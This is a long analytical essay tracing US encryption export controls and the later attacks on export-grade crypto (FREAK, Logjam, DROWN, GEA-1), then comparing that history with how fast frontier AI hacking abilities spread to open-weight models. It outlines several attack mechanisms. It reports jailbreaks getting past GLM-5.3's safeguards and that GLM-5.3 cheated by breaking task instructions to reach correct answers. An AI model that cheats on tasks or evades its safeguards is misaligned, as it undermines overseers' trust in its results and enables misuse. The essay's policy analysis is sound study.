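On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew its May opinion in Bernstein's favor. The government asked for a postponement, and the case file kept by EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein, lists an order moving the argument to March 2000. By then, new export rules were in force. The larger panel never ruled on the question, so the May opinion never became a lasting precedent. Diffie and Landau report that the government got the case declared moot.

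Peter Junger lost at first, when a federal court in Ohio decided in 1998 that encryption source code was not expressive enough for full First Amendment protection. An appeals court reversed this in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment does protect source code, and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new rules. Junger's appeal was the more durable win for free speech, but it came three months after those rules, so it could not have influenced them.

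### The rules of 14 January 2000

Gore announced the change of policy on 16 September 1999, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Key length no longer mattered much. What mattered was the kind of product and who was buying it:

| Export | What the exporter still had to do |
|---|---|
| Retail products, sold widely and in large numbers | Submit the product for one review, then ship it if the government did not object within 30 days |
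| Other products for foreign companies | Submit the product for review, but generally no licence for each sale |
| Other products for foreign governments | Get a licence |
| Free source code on the internet | Notify the Commerce Department |

Companies could now export a version of Windows with strong encryption almost anywhere, but not custom-made telephone switches. In July, after the European Union had relaxed its own controls, the United States dropped the licence requirement for exports to EU members and nine other countries. Companies exporting to those countries still had to submit products for review, but could ship them without waiting for the result.

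The government gave up control of the encryption that ordinary people and businesses used, but kept some control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for national telephone networks, so "repeal" is slightly too strong a word. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, call national communication systems the primary target of American communications intelligence, so the NSA kept much of what it cared about most.

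### Why the government gave in

Most of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees credited industry. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's interagency committee on encryption, called it "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Baker thought privacy groups had helped but could not have won without Silicon Valley. Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, disagreed and called the court rulings the main driver. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and only a minority of those invited agreed to talk. They were also mainly explaining the end of key escrow in about 1997, two years before the export controls ended.

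Court rulings explain only part of the later change. The Bernstein ruling covered source code, but the 2000 rules also freed browsers and operating systems that companies sold as object code. Even a final victory for Bernstein might not have helped Microsoft. McConnell remembered no mention of the lawsuits in the policy papers his group sent to the president, though he was describing the years before the May 1999 ruling. That ruling probably gave the government a reason to treat published source code more leniently, and the new rules let it avoid a possible defeat in the Supreme Court.

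Congress put more direct pressure on the administration. In 1999 a bill to relax the controls cleared all five House committees with jurisdiction. Earlier versions had fallen far short of the votes needed to override a veto, so the president may still have been able to block it. By changing the rules himself, he avoided a veto fight and kept the power to change them again. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

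Foreign products mattered partly because American companies might lose future sales to them. The surveys showed that a determined customer could buy strong encryption elsewhere, and industry warned that many more customers would do so. Baker says that "nobody looked too closely" at this claim, and that the NSA could not credibly dispute it because nobody relied on the agency for market research. The administration may have acted on a forecast of lost sales that nobody had properly tested, much as it had earlier acted on the FBI's forecast of unreadable wiretaps.

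Software companies had complained about the controls since at least 1993, but the growth of electronic commerce better explains why they won in 1999. When few people bought anything online, weak encryption cost most companies little. By 1998 a presidential advisory committee had found that many business customers would not buy software without encryption. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could sell the same strong encryption abroad. Free software, which had no single manufacturer for the government to license, was making the controls less effective. The controls were also becoming more expensive, and industry could afford to lobby politicians about them.

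### Had the agencies adapted?

The NSA approved the January and July 2000 changes, although it knew they would make more foreign traffic unreadable. It may have been ready for that, or it may have settled for the controls it was allowed to keep. Diffie and Landau add another possible reason. As the government increasingly justified its plans by pointing to drug dealers and terrorists, the plans came to suit police with a court order better than an agency that collects foreign messages in bulk, so the intelligence agencies had less and less reason to fight for them.

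Police had gained at least one new power from a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which let the government require telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. This helps when the company can access the unencrypted call, as it can when a mobile phone encrypts only the link to the nearest mast, but not when the callers encrypt the conversation themselves.

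The best evidence that police eventually coped with encryption is the government's annual wiretap report. Investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence they wanted. Blaze explains that a message encrypted on the network is usually readable on somebody's computer, where police can often get at it. But these figures are from ten years after the controls ended. They suggest that police overestimated the danger or adapted at some point, but not that the delay helped them. The low rate also suggests that most people under surveillance still weren't encrypting their calls.

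The NSA's best-documented adaptation to the spread of encryption seems to have begun roughly when the controls ended. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a programme called BULLRUN, which attacked widely used encryption with supercomputers, secret cooperation from companies and deliberate weaknesses in commercial products. A British intelligence document from 2010 says the NSA had led an aggressive effort "for the past decade". Jarvis and Martin infer that it began around 2000, possibly because the agency had lost the public argument. But the start date is uncertain, and the agency may have done earlier work that is still secret.

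The government did not reverse its decision after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress backed him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Diffie and Landau thought investigators were learning more from who was calling whom and from where, which encrypting a call does not hide, than from what the callers said.

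Baker still thinks the NSA was right about the danger. In 2021 he said the world was only beginning to feel the effects of unbreakable encryption in products everyone uses. If he is right, the agencies had about two more decades to prepare after the controls ended, several times the delay the controls probably gave them.

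## What export-grade encryption cost its users

Export-grade encryption used keys short enough for the government to find by searching, so anyone else with enough computers could find them too. By 1995, that included students. A year earlier, the journalist Steven Levy had described this encryption as strong enough to keep out casual intruders but not the government. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) quotes him in its history of the dispute.

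### How long a search took

To find out how long it takes to try every key, divide the number of keys by the search speed. According to Blaze and colleagues, a personal computer (PC) of late 1995 tested about 30,000 keys a second, a thousandth of the speed of a programmable chip. For a 40-bit key, that gives:

2⁴⁰ ÷ 30,000 ≈ 36.7 million seconds, or 424 days

On average the right key turns up halfway through, after 212 days. Thirty PCs working together would need about a week. For a 56-bit key, the same division gives:

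2⁵⁶ ÷ 30,000 ≈ 2.4 trillion seconds, or 76,000 years

Thirty PCs would then need almost 1,300 years on average. Someone with access to a university computer room could therefore break a 40-bit message for nothing, but had no hope with a 56-bit one. (The search speed also depends on the cipher. Diffie and Landau's estimate of a month for a single PC in 1992 is much more favourable to the attacker.)

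The first well-known public break came in August 1995, when researchers in Europe found a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's browser. Blaze and colleagues credit two graduate students at the École Polytechnique in Paris, who took a few days using the school's idle computers. Kehl and colleagues say several researchers took eight days. Both times are close to the week calculated above.

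In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student won a public contest by using a network of computers to find a 40-bit key in less than four hours. Assuming average luck, the network tested at least 38 million keys a second, only slightly faster than the $400 card that Blaze and colleagues had described a year earlier. With such a card, an individual could have done nearly as well without a university network.

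In July 1998 the digital rights group EFF built a machine that broke DES, the 56-bit standard. The machine cost less than $250,000 and tested 92 billion keys a second, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. Trying every 56-bit key at that speed would take nine days, but EFF found the right one after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of them. In January 1999 an improved version took 22 hours. The original machine could have tried every 40-bit key in twelve seconds.

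EFF wanted to show that the government was understating how weak DES was. Robert Litt of the Justice Department had told Congress about a search that took 14,000 computers more than four months, but a purpose-built machine was far more efficient than thousands of ordinary computers.

### How long a key had to be

In their 1996 report, Blaze and colleagues worked out the shortest key that would protect a message from each kind of attacker:

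| Attacker in late 1995 | Budget | Shortest adequate key |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker using borrowed computer time | Almost nothing | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 60 bits |
| Large company | $10 million | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 75 bits |

A 40-bit key was too short to stop any attacker on the list. A DES key was long enough to stop a small business but not a department of a large company.

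The cost of finding a key matters as much as the time it takes, because a thief will only break a message worth more than the search costs. Someone who ran programmable chips continuously for three years could find 40-bit keys for about eight cents each, and custom chips cut that to a tenth of a cent. One stolen credit card number would easily cover either cost. A 56-bit key cost $5,000 with programmable chips or $38 with custom ones, so a thief without custom chips would have needed a much more valuable target.

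The report recommended at least 90 bits for new systems, partly because ciphers tend to stay in use longer than the products that contain them. Companies were still building DES into products when it was already about twenty years old.

The one-day meeting behind the report was supported by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group of software companies that wanted looser export rules and so stood to gain from an alarming answer. But readers could check the arithmetic, and EFF's machine later provided a rough test. It would have taken an average of four and a half days to find a DES key. For $300,000, slightly more than EFF spent, the report had predicted 3 hours with custom chips or 19 days with programmable ones. The 3-hour estimate may have been too short for DES, but neither figure made 40-bit keys look any safer.

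### Why Americans got weak encryption too

A company could legally sell a product with strong encryption at home and a weaker version abroad. Kehl and colleagues report that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate versions for foreign markets. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions.

Diffie and Landau explain why making a second, more secure version for Americans was so expensive. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it had to design a product it could export. Encryption works best when engineers build it in from the start, so it was hard to add a stronger cipher for Americans at the end. The two versions also had to work with each other. And if a company advertised the more secure American version, foreign customers would learn that they were getting something worse.

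Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have paid these costs if enough Americans had demanded better security. Weak encryption in the United States was therefore partly due to low demand for anything stronger.

Even Americans with strong encryption lost protection when they communicated with people abroad who had export-grade software. If a supplier in Paris had a browser limited to 40-bit encryption, its connection to a company in Chicago could use only 40 bits, even if the company's software supported more. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a group that opposed the controls, raised this problem with Congress in 1999. He also argued that criminals and hostile governments could already get the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people still lacked it in everyday products.

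### Estimates of lost sales

The Economic Strategy Institute made the best-known estimate of the commercial damage, projecting in April 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over the next five years. Kehl and colleagues cite the study without saying who paid for it. They wrote for New America's Open Technology Institute, which was arguing for strong encryption in 2015.

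The institute's total included lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, savings that companies would miss by using the internet less, and indirect effects on the rest of the economy. The last three are real costs, but they are much harder to estimate than lost sales.

The projection averages $7 billion to $19 billion a year. Kehl and colleagues elsewhere put all electronic commerce in the United States at about $28 billion in 2000. The two numbers measure different things, but it is hard to believe that the annual damage would have equaled two-thirds of the country's online trade, as the upper estimate implies. The forecast also can't be checked against what happened, because the government lifted most of the controls less than two years into the five-year period.

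The Commerce Department and the NSA were more cautious in their study. They reported that export sales could increase significantly if companies could sell stronger encryption, in some cases "by orders of magnitude". This was a notable admission, since both agencies were enforcing the controls. But very small foreign sales can grow a hundredfold without bringing in much money, so the statement doesn't support a figure in the billions. Brokat's success in German internet banking remains better evidence that American companies lost customers, although it doesn't provide a total.

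### Weak options that stayed in use

The government dropped the limit on key length for most products in January 2000. In March 2015, researchers announced that an attacker could still force many browsers and websites to use export-grade encryption.

A browser and a website start a secure connection by agreeing on a set of ciphers. In the 1990s, websites had to accept weak ciphers so that people with export browsers could connect. Many operators never turned the weak ciphers off, and programmers left the code for them in the software libraries that browsers and servers share.

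The 2015 attack, called FREAK, required the attacker to control some part of the network between the user and the website, such as a public Wi-Fi point. It worked in three steps:

1. The browser asked for normal encryption. The attacker intercepted the request and asked the website for the export version instead.
2. The website sent back a temporary public key of 512 bits, the old export limit. The attacker passed it on, and a bug made the browser accept it, although the browser had never asked for a weak key.
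3. The attacker worked out the matching private key by factoring a 512-bit number, and could then read and alter everything the user and the website sent each other.

In 2015, factoring an export-grade key took several hours and cost as little as $100, according to the web security publisher Feisty Duck. That was usually too slow to do while a user waited for a page to load, but many servers kept the same temporary key for a long time, so an attacker could break it once and use it on later connections.

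Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade keys. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted them, along with 9.6% of the million most popular domains that offered secure connections. Users were at risk only if their browser also had the bug, as Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome on Android did.

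Most of the exposed servers seemed to belong to content delivery networks, companies that host copies of other organisations' websites. *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, lists the websites of the White House, the tax service and the NSA among those at risk, along with the FBI's page for tips. A few companies could fix a large part of the problem, and a later scan found that the share of trusted servers at risk had fallen to 6.5%. Among the million most popular domains it had fallen only to 8.5%, probably because many of their operators had to change their own settings.

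Another attack from 2015, Logjam, exploited Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on a key. Each side combines its own secret number with a large public prime number, which export rules had limited to 512 bits. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found that 92% of the popular sites that still offered the export version used one of just two primes. This greatly reduced the computation needed for the attack, because most of it depends only on the prime and can be reused. After a week of calculations for each prime, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for part of that time, they needed only about 70 seconds to break any connection that used it.

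Fixing the FREAK bug did not stop Logjam, because Logjam exploited a flaw in the rules, or protocol, that browsers and servers follow. A server signed its prime to prove that the prime was genuine, but the signature did not cover the type of encryption the prime was meant for. An attacker could therefore present a weak prime as part of a normal connection.

The DROWN attack, published in 2016 (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, *DROWN*), could harm people whose browsers had no bug and never used export-grade encryption. It exploited servers that still accepted SSLv2, an obsolete 1990s protocol with 40-bit options. An attacker recorded about 1,000 modern connections and sent altered pieces of them to the old service in some 40,000 further connections. The old service encrypted its replies with 40-bit keys, and breaking those keys gradually revealed the secret behind one of the modern connections.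 The attack took 2⁵⁰ trial encryptions, enough to try every 40-bit key 1,024 times.

A website that didn't run SSLv2 was still vulnerable if another machine, such as the company's email server, used the same long-term key and accepted SSLv2. In a talk about the attack, Aviram (2016) estimated that a simple version would cost $21,000 in computing and take 114 days. With highly optimised software on rented graphics chips, the team carried out the attack in less than eight hours for $440.

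| Attack | Weak option | Share of browser-trusted servers exposed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit temporary key | 36.7% | Hours, about $100 |
| Logjam | 512-bit prime | 3.4% | One week per prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |
| DROWN | 40-bit keys in SSLv2 | 22% | Under 8 hours, $440 |

These shares overlap, so they can't be added together.

Each attack also needed a mistake unrelated to export policy. FREAK needed a browser bug, Logjam a badly designed signature, and DROWN an obsolete protocol that experts had considered broken since 1996. A faster version of DROWN relied on a separate programming error and did not need the large search. Website operators also had about fifteen years to switch off options that nobody needed any more. FREAK and Logjam still depended on the export rules, because without them programmers would have had no reason to write the weak options.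 The controls delayed strong default encryption by perhaps five years, but the weak options they produced endangered users for about fifteen years after the rules changed.

### A hidden weakness in mobile phones

European export rules left a similar problem in mobile phones. GEA-1, a cipher from the 1990s, protected data sent over GPRS, an early system for mobile internet access. Its key has 64 bits, but Stennes, Rotella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that an attacker could break it in about 2⁴⁰ steps. Trying every 64-bit key would take about 17 million times as many.

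The cipher first uses the key to fill three blocks of memory. Two of them hold 64 bits in total and should have 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the design allows only 2⁴⁰. The attacker lists the 2³² possible states of the third block in a table, then checks, for each of the 2⁴⁰ states of the other two, whether the table contains a state consistent with the intercepted data. The attack needs 44.5 gigabytes of memory and 65 bits of data whose unencrypted form the attacker already knows.

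*Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Leurent, 2022) gives evidence that the designers weakened GEA-1 on purpose. The researchers generated a million random designs of the same type, and even the worst of them allowed 2⁵⁵ states. Leurent also notes that France permitted the export of encryption with 40-bit security at the time. A spokesperson for ETSI, the European standards body that designed the cipher, said ETSI had followed "export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1", according to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*.

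Buyers of American export software could find out that they were getting 40-bit encryption, but ETSI kept the design of GEA-1 secret and let phone users believe they had 64-bit encryption, so those users had no reason to take extra precautions. The weakness also long outlasted its purpose. Phone makers should have removed GEA-1 by 2013, but Ruhr University Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) reports that researchers found it in Android phones and iPhones that were current at the time. ETSI (2023) acknowledged that export rules still determine the strength of the encryption in TETRA, another European standard, which more than 120 countries use for critical radio services.

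### Why so few losses are on record

Defenders of the controls can fairly reply that there are hardly any documented thefts that resulted from export-grade encryption. Students and campaigners broke the keys in the 1990s to show they were weak, and researchers discovered the later attacks.

The lack of documented thefts is reasonable evidence that criminals did not exploit the weakness on a large scale. If they had stolen many thousands of card numbers this way, banks would probably have noticed a pattern. Criminals also had easier options, such as fake emails, which can reach millions of people at once. To use FREAK or Logjam, a thief had to get between a particular user and a particular website. The large shares of exposed servers therefore overstate the danger to an ordinary shopper.

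The lack of reported harm is much weaker evidence about spying, because an eavesdropper who copies a message and breaks it later takes nothing that the victim would miss. A company that loses a contract to a foreign rival may never find out that somebody read its bid. The public learned that the NSA could decrypt some virtual private networks, which companies use to protect their internal traffic, only because someone leaked the agency's documents. Adrian and colleagues think the agency may have done it by breaking 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman. If so, it could easily have broken the weaker 512-bit version used in export-grade encryption.

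Export-grade encryption may also still cause harm. Anyone who recorded a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in 1996 can break it today much faster than they could have then. A card number from 1996 expired long ago, but a medical record can stay sensitive for the rest of the patient's life.

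## How long a frontier AI capability can be held back

Export controls slowed the sale of encryption products, but the ciphers were already public. AI developers reveal much less about their best closed models. An outsider who wants the same ability has to train a model independently, train one on the closed model's answers, or steal the closed model's weights. Falling costs let more people use that ability each year. Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models between two and seven months behind closed ones.

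### How a closed model's abilities spread

The leading AI companies use similar methods and chips, so they often reach the same ability within months without copying each other. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI ranked its jump in hacking ability alongside Mythos Preview's. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating even the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

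Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. That didn't immediately help attackers, because OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its strongest hacking models. Independent discovery also ended the secrecy of public-key encryption, but it took about five years. AI companies can expect less time, since competitors learn from an announcement what is possible and already have staff and data centres devoted to it. However, those competitors also need many advanced chips, which cryptographers did not need.

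Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, is cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so its answers could have contributed only to the last stage of GLM-5.2's training.

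Chinese developers released little of note for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and many people took this as proof that Chinese models depended on distillation. In October the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best closed models with those defences still in place. The commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, concludes that Chinese progress can't depend entirely on distillation. That seems right, but Moonshot might have collected answers from Anthropic's models before the defences improved, so the episode doesn't show how much distillation helps.

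A customer of a closed model gets only samples of its output, whereas the buyer of an encryption program gets the program itself. A restricted release denies most would-be copiers even those samples. It also keeps the model from defenders in allied countries, as The Next Web points out.

Theft would be the fastest way to obtain a restricted model. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 753 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in under two hours. The thief would have a complete working copy, as anyone who downloaded PGP did. Zimmermann gave PGP away, but a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, and no published estimate of the lag would reflect the theft.

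Falling costs then let more people use a capability. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at a simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same amount of text would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

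Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the research group's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A strong cipher ran on an ordinary PC from the start. If the 2025 pattern still holds, an AI capability instead reaches rival companies first, then anyone with a rack of expensive chips, and within about a year anyone with a good gaming computer.

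### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst could do some of them, but eight require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, so it was four months behind.

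The other kind is a simulated computer network. In the one AISI describes in most detail, the model has to complete 32 steps in order across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks, and they contain no defenders who might notice an intruder. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In similar tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

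The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, but puts its overall ability on par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January, compared with three months in an October 2025 study. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its score could plausibly lie between 148 and 159, an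 11-point range that is wider than the average gap of 8 points. Errors that affect all the models equally would cancel out, but the lag for any single model is still a rough estimate.

For hacking alone, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, compare it with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that the gap is measured back from October. GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, so on that reading it was only about five months behind at release.

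In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka separates the two ways of counting. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat each open-weight model's score to when that open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best one was then 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

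| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

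CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking than for general ability, while the Epoch researchers found the opposite. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether hacking ability spreads faster than other abilities. It also doesn't show that the hacking lag grew between July and October, because the testers used different tasks and may have counted from different dates.

Most of these estimates could understate the lag. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the questions can end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software engineering test, though the two had matched at hacking.

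### From lag to lead time

Because the lag counts only from one release date to another, it can differ from lead time at both ends.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score privately some time before release. If a company lets a few software makers use a model during two months of testing before release, those defenders gain two months that the lag, measured from release, does not include. Defenders who get access after release have less time than the lag.

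Attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model before its weights are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own service from 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), twelve days before its weights were released. Counting from that date cuts the lag from 64 days to 52. Moonshot could monitor its customers during those twelve days, so careful attackers may have preferred to wait for the weights.

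Many attackers also need time to learn how to use a new model. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits then circulating weren't very good, and that most hackers lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. This lack of skill probably gave defenders more time against ordinary criminals than the lag suggests, but little extra time against a government's hackers.

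The lag also varies from one model to the next, which an average doesn't show. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 at 95 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71. The average of these is about 99 days. If a software maker relies on that average and schedules its last repairs for day 95, but the next open-weight model arrives after 71 days, attackers have 24 days to exploit any flaws not yet repaired. The shortest recent lag is therefore a safer basis for planning than the average.

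The choice of benchmark matters even more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that used different tests, considered Llama 3.1 405B the first open model to close the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Defenders need to know how long attackers will wait for one particular ability, and a general score doesn't measure that.

### Catching up with Mythos Preview

AISI warned that its July estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump of April 2026. There was good reason to expect a longer wait. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), a review of the public evidence for Epoch AI, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If open-weight models kept improving at the old rate, four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched it in 11 to 14 months, between March and June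 2027.

As early as June, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was roughly as good as Mythos at detecting flaws in targeted tests. But Ho found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in practice, so its lead there may never have been large. Its clearest advantage was in building exploits.

ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures exploit-building more directly. It uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker wants. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the possible credit and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%.

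Open-weight models then improved quickly. In July, CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32%. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that K3 never reached the final stage, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on about 20. K3's score therefore came entirely from partial credit for earlier stages.

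In August, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, about three points below CAISI's result for Mythos Preview. Companies often test their own products generously, but Z.ai's other results are close to CAISI's. It scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, three points higher than CAISI did, and Kimi K3 at 32%, the same as CAISI. If Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 was also three points too high, the model was about six points behind Mythos Preview.

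Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that it can build complete exploits on its own and that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the result as a near match with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call a free competitor dangerous. But it also had a reason to make its own restriction look effective, and admitting that the head start had lasted only about five months makes the restriction look less effective.

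Tests by the security company Irregular complicate this picture a little. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could complete attacks with several stages, but that in separate tests it broke the instructions to get the right answers. Such cheating can inflate a score, but that is only partly reassuring, since a criminal won't mind if a model ignores rules as long as the attack works.

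An open-weight model therefore came very close to Mythos Preview at building exploits around the end of August 2026, four to five months after Anthropic announced the latter. Anthropic had improved its models by then. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so defenders with access to it still had a much better tool than GLM-5.3.

Matching the jump took no longer than matching ordinary progress, probably because Z.ai trained for it. The company gave GLM-5.2 more practice in simulated workspaces rather than building a new model. The practice included tasks that involved searching for security flaws, and the model was rewarded for succeeding. AI agents helped build the workspaces, and other agents checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew more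 than the company had intended.

A developer with a capable model can apparently reproduce a jump in hacking ability within months, without copying the leader's answers or starting from scratch, so the older trend is a poor guide to how quickly the next jump will spread.

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners could try the model in controlled environments during that time. Ordinary subscribers could already use it through Z.ai's own service. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited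 safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics quoted by Baptista and Chen expected these safeguards to be harder to enforce once the weights were public, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used the model. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

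The two weeks could have been more useful for fixing software, but they left little time for users to install the patches. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found had taken two weeks on average to fix. If GLM-5.3's partners found a similar flaw on the first day, its patch would have been ready at about the same time as the weights. Epoch AI later showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working exploits, so users who had not yet installed the patch would have been exposed.

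The delay was also less complete than it looked, because Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the main model. The licence lets anyone use and modify the smaller model, though it may be much worse at hacking. Still, the delay did Z.ai's customers almost no harm, so even a few early repairs could have justified it.

### When a developer delays its own training

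A developer can also delay a capability by training its next model later. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend), while continuing smaller-scale research.

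Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI may advance, modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). They estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length.

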